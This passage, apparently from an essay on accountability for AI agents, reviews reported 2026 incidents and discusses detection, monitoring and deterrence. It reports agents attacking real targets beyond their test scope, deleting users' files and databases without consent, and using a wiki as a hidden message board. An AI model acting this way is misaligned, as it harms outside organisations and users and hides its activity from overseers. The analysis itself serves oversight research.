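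Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. So the harm became known because the responsible party searched its own records and reported itself. A customer in the same position might do neither. If the invented firm's director found the payment company's address in her logs, she would face no consequences for staying silent unless somebody else noticed.

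OpenAI said it had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. A security official at Services Australia, the victim, wrote that he would seek an agreement that OpenAI would not publicise the breach without mutual consent. When both sides would rather keep an incident quiet, the responsible party faces less risk to its reputation, and that risk is one of the stronger reasons for an honest firm to be careful.

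Outsiders do sometimes notice. Fortune (2026) described a report by independent researchers that OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. About half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, which made the agents unusually easy to trace, though anyone can choose such a name.

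### Tests that reached real targets

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar failures, in which Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a harmful software package published by one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. An identity check would have found nothing wrong, since Anthropic was testing its own models and the error was in the set-up.

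A mistake in the scope can also lead an agent to attack the wrong target. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test by Irregular, a company that evaluates OpenAI's models for cybersecurity risks. Irregular had invented a target, but the name it chose matched a real web address, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the model broke into the real website. The director could make the same mistake by mistyping a client's address, and her agent would then attack a stranger while following her instructions.

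### How often agents go out of bounds

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in one set of 122 test runs. All of them occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. At that rate, someone who tried an agent 20 times before putting it to work would have an 18% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

Rarer failures are harder to rule out. If the director tests her agent 100 times without a problem, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean 11 bad nights a year. To be 95% confident that the agent strays less than once a year, she would need about 1,100 runs without a problem. The tests would also have to resemble the real work, and a practice website differs from a real one in having no payment company behind it.

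The institute also ran simulated attacks with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim by tampering with software that the victim gets from somebody else. The whole environment was simulated, and OpenAI's cybersecurity filters were switched off.

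Those conditions make the figures a poor estimate of what an ordinary customer would see, but more relevant to customers with trusted access, for whom OpenAI has loosened some of the same protections. The comparison also suggests that a customer can't assume a newer model will stay in bounds more reliably. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Cyber strayed much less often than its predecessor, but in the institute's tests Astra strayed more than four times as often as the older model. A director who upgraded the model behind her nightly program would need to test the agent again, even if she had not changed her own code.

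### Customers who lost their own files

The clearest case involving ordinary customers is that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that the model deleted users' files and entire operational databases without their consent. OpenAI had warned of risks beforehand. The entry's summary is machine-written and gives little detail on how many people lost data or what permissions they had given their agents, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's report on its own failure.

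It is still a useful test of the fifth premise, because the customers were also the victims. Nobody else had to notice the damage, trace it or impose a sanction, since the loss was itself the sanction. Few people have a stronger reason to control an agent than someone whose own database it can delete. Either these customers could not control their agents, or they had decided that restricting them was not worth the trouble.

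The second explanation may well account for many of the losses. Users can keep backups or deny an agent permission to delete anything, and those who skip these precautions may have thought a disaster unlikely. If so, accountability failed because the customers misjudged the risk, and a larger penalty would have helped only if it made them reconsider that risk.

### Paying for harm as a reason to take care

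Supporters of accountability can answer that it was never supposed to stop every accident. It deters deliberate misuse by making crime unprofitable. An honest customer gains nothing from an accident, but accountability gives her a reason to take precautions. If she has to pay for the harm her agent does, she will test it more, restrict what it can reach and watch it more closely.

In Shavell's model of accidents, a person who must pay for the harm she causes buys a precaution only if it costs less than the losses it is expected to prevent. Suppose that an accidental attack on the payment company would cost $1,000,000, and that the director's agent has a 10% chance of causing one in a year. Blocking outgoing traffic to unapproved addresses would cost her $5,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%. Her expected losses would fall from $100,000 to $10,000, so she does it. Paying somebody to watch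 the agent overnight as well would cost $80,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.1%. That would reduce her expected losses by only $9,000, so she doesn't do it.

This result is fairly favourable for accountability. The cheap precaution prevents nine accidents in ten, and the firm would buy it even with assets of only $60,000, because it would still save $5,400 a year. Far more money had to be at stake to deter the dishonest director from stealing customer records. Poor detection also matters less here. If only one accidental attack in five came to light, the firm with enough assets would still save $18,000 a year by using the list.

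The calculation fails if the director misjudges the danger. If she believes the chance of an accident is 0.1% a year and the list would cut it to 0.01%, she expects to save only $900 and doesn't buy it. OpenAI probably made a mistake of this kind before July. It had tested its isolated environment and already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it had not extended that monitoring to the tests from which the agents escaped.

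Some evidence suggests that precautions work. After the attack, OpenAI ran the same kind of test with the scaffold and standing instructions from its own products. In these preliminary experiments, agents could compromise outside infrastructure less often by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also reported that the automatic reviewer in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved some of its monitoring methods with the incident in mind, so they might do worse against an unfamiliar attack.

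Most of these protections are in the scaffold or around it. A customer who uses Codex gets many of them ready-made, while the invented firm would have to build them. The figures support both sides, because an accountable customer can make her agent much safer, but the provider can't see whether she has done so.

### What followed for OpenAI

After July, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models, kept its largest planned training run on hold and withdrew the research model that had done most of the damage. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day using its models to review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, Information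 Age reported.

OpenAI also became faster at telling victims. Kwon said that it now monitored training in real time, which had allowed it to tell the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than the earlier 84 days. But an agent had again got into a government system, so although OpenAI had become much better at noticing the harm, it still did not fully prevent it.

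Other companies took precautions too. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused some riskier training for several weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI was to blame, Anthropic also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and said it had found none. Companies apparently learn from a rival's public failure even when no one holds them responsible for it.

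The number of known incidents rose as OpenAI looked harder. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) covered the first reports under a new disclosure scheme in September. A month later, Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported cases involving financial, medical and government data, two of which OpenAI rated critical. OpenAI discovered and disclosed those two only months after they happened. A developer that never searched its records would have had fewer incidents to announce, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of carelessness.

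The external consequences were milder than the publicity suggests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Kwon apologised in person, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Australia set up a task force, began considering whether the access had broken its laws and discussed compulsory reporting, which OpenAI said it would welcome. In the United States, Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. But Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it can't have been a response to that disclosure.

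The pause in OpenAI's work was also short. Its largest training run restarted on 28 August, two days after the technical report came out, and by November the company had released GPT-6 Cyber.

It is hard to say how much of the new care came from accountability. Everybody knew who OpenAI was before July, but it still did not monitor these tests. Then both OpenAI and the public learned how badly its agents could behave. OpenAI also had a separate reason to tighten its controls, since it expected its forthcoming Astra model to be more dangerous. Nobody can compare OpenAI with an otherwise identical developer that had the same accident in secret, or whose victims never learned its name.

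The developers in these cases are also far from typical customers. They had the logs, staff and money to reconstruct what their agents had done, and journalists and legislators were watching. Their agents were more dangerous than most, since many ran without the protections that customers normally get, and some had instructions to hack. A firm of a dozen people would have a safer model but less ability to investigate. No parliament would summon its director, but she would answer to her clients, her insurer and, if the payment company found out, perhaps that company's lawyers.
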